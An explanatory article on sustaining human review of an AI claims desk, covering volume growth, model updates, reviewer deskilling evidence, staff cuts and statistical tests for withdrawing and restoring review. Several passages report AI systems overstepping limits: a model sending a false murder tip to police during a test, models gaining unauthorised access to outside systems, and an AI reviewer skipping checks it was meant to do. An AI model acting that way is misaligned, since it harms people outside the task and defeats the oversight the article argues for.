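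A regulator can also apply the same rule to every competitor. If all claims firms have to review refusals, none can undercut the others by dropping the work, and the extra 27 hours a day becomes a normal part of doing business. Anthropic's explanation for abandoning its pause is, in effect, an argument for such a rule. Lawmakers can draw on voluntary promises when they write one. GovAI says company safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

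A regulator has these advantages only if it inspects. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one full-time position to enforce its new act, and a customer's auditor who reads 300 files a month may well see more of one firm's reviews than the state's enforcer ever will. Private specialists can also do the inspecting while the state guarantees their access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help with evaluators' funding, access and independence.

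## Keeping review going as volumes, models and budgets change

Contracts and outside evaluators deter a firm from dropping review on purpose. Review can also get worse unintentionally, because the claims, the AI and the staff all change after the firm sets up its review process.

### More claims for the same reviewers

If the claims desk's volume grows by 30% in a year and the firm hires nobody, the 11 reviewers will have 3.3 minutes for each file instead of 4.3. If volume doubles, they will have 2.1 minutes.

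| Decisions a day | Minutes per decision | AI errors | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 20 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 1,300 | 3.3 | 26 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 | 40 | 14.0 | 26.0 |

Managers should track the time available per file, which they can work out from a forecast before the claims arrive. Counting the errors caught each day is misleading, because the count rises with volume even if review isn't improving. With growth of 30% a year, the time per file falls below four minutes after just over three months. If recruiting and training a reviewer takes that long, the firm has to start as soon as it sees the forecast. By the end of the year it would need 15 reviewers working. If it can't pay for them, it should formally take the files where errors would do the least harm out of review.

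### A new version of the AI

An update can make the AI more accurate and still increase the number of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a new version makes 15 errors a day instead of 20, but ten of the 15 are of a new kind that takes reviewers 20 minutes on average to find. Reviewers catch about two of those ten and three of the five familiar ones, so they miss about ten errors a day instead of 8.5.

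The monthly report may not show this. The catch rate for seeded errors stays at 58% because the firm is still planting the old kinds of error, and overrides fall, as they would if the AI had improved. The first visible sign will probably be an audit of an approval, or a successful appeal, that reveals an error unlike any the firm seeds.

The firm can find out sooner by running the new version on last month's closed claims before it goes live. The two versions disagree on every claim that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong, so auditors can find the new errors by reading only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 3% of 20,000 claims, reading all 600 files would take 80 hours at eight minutes each. Reading a random 150 of them would take 20 hours and should reveal the most common new errors. The firm can then seed those errors and use them in training.

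All this depends on knowing that the AI has changed. A firm that buys its AI should require the vendor to announce updates, and should log which version made each decision.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. The researchers looked only at procedures that doctors performed without the tool, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

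Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have come to depend on the tool, but the study wasn't randomised, and the season or the mix of patients could also explain the change. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss and calls the result an early signal.

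*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting change in a larger study, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

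| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after they stopped using it as before they started.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the months when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the exposure ends. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the tool was on, which would be more consistent with a change in how doctors search than with a loss of knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the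 experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI enough to lose anything, since it made no measurable difference to them even while they had it.

The Norwegian study does not rule out a small loss. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, which is below that interval, although the two studies counted different growths. The evidence on less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

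Other studies also provide evidence against a general decline in doctors' unaided skill. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not fall after hospitals introduced AI, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, the experience doctors gained over those three years could have masked a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

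Claims reviewers are in much the same position as the Polish doctors, because they work with the AI every day. The evidence doesn't show that they will lose skill, but the firm can check with little extra work, because the review screen saves each reviewer's first answer before it shows the AI's recommendation. The firm can then track how often those first answers are right on files with seeded errors. With 95 such files a month, comparing one quarter with the next gives the firm about an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 58% to 46%.

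If first answers get worse, reviewers need more practice at deciding whole claims themselves. In the four-tier arrangement, people already decide 20 suspected fraud cases a day without the AI. The firm could train all its reviewers for this work instead of leaving it to two specialists, and each would handle roughly two cases a day without the AI. None of the colonoscopy studies tested this remedy.

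### Cuts that remove experienced people

Suppose a budget cut removes three of the 11 reviewers, which saves 1,170 minutes a day. The remaining eight have 3.1 minutes per file and miss about 2.2 more errors a day than the 11 did, which loses about 1,320 minutes. The net loss is only about 150 minutes a day, because the desk was already near the point where another minute of checking saves only one minute.

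The calculation changes if the three people who leave know the policies best. If the remaining reviewers take an average of seven minutes to find an error instead of five, they miss about 4.3 more errors each day than the team did before the cut. Those errors take up about 2,560 minutes, more than twice the time the firm saves. A budget that lists only the number of posts looks the same in both cases. Voluntary redundancy can easily lead to the worse one, since long-serving staff often qualify for the largest payments.

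The firm can see whether it depends on a few people by looking at who settles disagreements between reviewers and the AI. If one adjuster settles most of them, losing that adjuster will do far more damage than losing an average reviewer. Before making a cut permanent, the firm should let the smaller team work alone for a month. The usual 95 seeded errors are enough to reveal a fall in the catch rate from 58% to 36%, as the worse case implies. The firm could also keep departing experts part-time as second reviewers, and have junior adjusters settle whole claims so they can eventually replace the experts.

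### Quiet periods

After several months without a scandal, review starts to look like a waste of money, and skipping it begins to feel normal. In an earlier example, one in a thousand escaped errors caused a loss of 600,000 minutes. With full review, the claims desk would get through 39% of half-years without such a case, compared with only 11% without any review. A quiet half-year is therefore more likely if review is working, so it is a poor reason to cut review.

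A good record can also make reviewers check less, even when they know they should distrust it. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, one version of the instructions understated the error rate but warned the reviewer to treat claims about past performance as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the stated rate unverified and then checked nothing. People may behave differently, but the firm shouldn't rely on a reminder to keep reviewers alert. It should keep seeding errors during quiet periods so that reviewers still encounter some.

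Sometimes no problems are reported only because nobody has noticed them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but didn't know where it came from. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

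Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed such cases, says that those the company has identified had minimal real-world impact. The delay is more useful to a firm that monitors its own AI. The call to the police came 81 days after the tip. Anthropic didn't discover the tip for the first 72 of those days, and nobody outside the company complained in the meantime. If a new kind of error escaped the claims desk's review twice a day and went unnoticed for that long, it would affect about 100 claimants.

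A search through old records can also miss cases if some records are left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for tests in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found three incidents but omitted a set of transcripts that should have been included. The company noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass, and found nothing else as serious.

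The claims desk can guard against the same gap by checking each month that the total of letters and payments sent out matches the total of decisions from which auditors drew their sample. If the totals differ, auditors had no chance of picking some decisions. The firm should also record how many days pass between each wrong decision and its discovery. If that number is rising, a lack of recent complaints is weaker evidence that recent decisions were right.

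### Testing whether review can stop

Sometimes a firm should stop reviewing. In another part of Lijo's experiment, an AI drafted 140 financial briefs without an error. At the stakes Lijo had set, about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to justify skipping the check, though Lijo adds that this was possible "only because someone counted".

Suppose the claims AI improves until it is wrong 0.5% of the time, below the break-even rate of 0.85%. Reviewing every decision for 4.3 minutes still takes 4,290 minutes a day, but saves only about 1,700 minutes by catching about three of the five daily errors. The firm would gain about 43 hours a day by stopping these reviews. But it doesn't know the true error rate and has to estimate it from a sample.

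The earlier test, which requires 352 checked decisions without an error, is a poor one here because an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time would pass it only about 17% of the time. The firm would probably go on paying for a review it doesn't need. A larger sample that allows some errors gives a good AI a better chance of passing without making the test easier for a bad one.

| Decisions checked | AI errors allowed | Chance of passing if 0.5% are wrong | Chance of passing if 0.25% are wrong |
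|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 352 | 0 | 17% | 41% |
| 1,240 | 5 | 41% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 58% | 99% |
| 3,430 | 20 | 80% | over 99% |

In every row, an AI at the break-even rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

These figures hold only if auditors find every error. If they find only 80%, the firm must divide each sample size by 0.8, so the largest test needs about 4,290 decisions. Auditing them at eight minutes each takes 572 hours, the same as eight days of the current review. The firm would recover that time within about 13 working days of stopping.

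The audit has to cover the AI's original decisions, including those that reviewers later overrode. The monthly audit of approvals is not enough, because reviewers have already removed more than half of the errors from the approved decisions.

The firm must also fix the start date and the sample size before it begins. If it instead waits for 352 correct decisions in a row, even an AI at the break-even rate will eventually produce them, after about 2,200 decisions on average. Repeating a failed test on the same version causes a similar problem, because each attempt gives a bad AI another chance to pass by luck.

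### Testing each kind of decision

Some kinds of decision can still need review when the AI's overall error rate is only 0.5%. Suppose the AI's errors fall by three-quarters in each of the claims desk's four tiers. The overall rate is then 0.5%, but the AI is still wrong on 1% of refusals. Each wrong refusal loses 800 minutes, which puts the break-even rate for refusals at about 0.63%, so the firm should keep reviewing them. It could cut the time per refusal from nine minutes to 2.3, by Lijo's formula. Large payments would still need about four minutes each, down from 11. A firm that tested only the overall rate would have stopped reviewing both.

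If a company divides claims into many kinds and stops reviewing those that do well in the audit, some of those kinds will have done well by luck. In Lijo's example, an AI gets 80% of its work right on every kind of task. If auditors check ten pieces of work for each task and call the AI reliable on that task when at least nine are right, about 38% of the tasks qualify, and the AI appears to be 93% accurate on them. To correct for this, auditors can use half of the audited files to choose which kinds of claim to stop reviewing, and the other half to estimate the error rates for those kinds.

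Severe errors need their own test. With the rare 600,000-minute losses included, the desk's break-even rate is 0.42%, so an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time should still have a reviewer. The firm should define a severe error in advance, for example a wrong refusal that leaves a family without a home, and decide how many it can tolerate.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare, severe errors. To be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than one in 5,000 decisions, auditors would need to spend 2,000 hours checking about 15,000 decisions without finding one. A faster method is to test the AI on 300 closed or invented claims where a mistake would be severe. If it gets all of them right, its error rate on similar claims is probably below 1%. With ten such claims a day, that could still mean one severe error every two weeks, so the firm may well decide to have a person review those claims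 permanently.

### Withdrawing review in stages

When a kind of decision has passed its tests, the firm can stop reviewing it gradually:

1. For four weeks, a random tenth of these decisions go out without review.
2. For the next eight weeks, a random half do.
3. After that, the firm reviews none of them before they take effect, but auditors keep checking a random sample.

Because the firm chooses at random which files get a reviewer, it can compare complaints, appeals and reopened files between those with a reviewer and those without. The stages can also reveal problems that the tests couldn't. For instance, some claimants may start sending false claims once they realise that nobody reads them. The firm should keep all its reviewers until the last stage is running smoothly, and they can help with the audits in the meantime.

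The permanent sample can be fairly small. A desk that has stopped full review and checks 30 random decisions a day, at eight minutes each, spends 80 hours a month on them, less than 6% of the time full review took. Auditors who notice 80% of errors should find two or three a month if the AI's error rate stays at 0.5%, and nine or ten if it returns to 2%.

### Conditions for bringing review back

The firm should write down the conditions for restoring review before it stops, while nobody has a saving to defend. For this desk, any of the following would be enough:

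- Auditors find seven errors in one month or 13 in three months.
- Anyone discovers a severe error.
- The AI, the policy wording or the mix of claims changes significantly. Review then returns for the affected decisions until they pass a new test.
- Auditors complete fewer than 500 of the month's 600 checks.

The monthly limit would cause a false alarm about once in seven years and would detect a return to a 2% error rate within a month 84% of the time. It would detect a rise to 1% in only about one month in five, while the three-month limit would detect that rise about two times in three. The rule about unfinished checks is there because a busy manager could otherwise avoid bad results by letting the audits lapse.

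Restoring review also takes people. Two remaining reviewers could read only about 180 files a day at the old pace. The firm can prepare by having trained adjusters in other departments review claims one day a month, so they can step in at short notice. Until enough of them are available, the AI should only make recommendations on the affected decisions, even if claims have to wait. Anthropic took a similar precaution after its delayed discovery. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".
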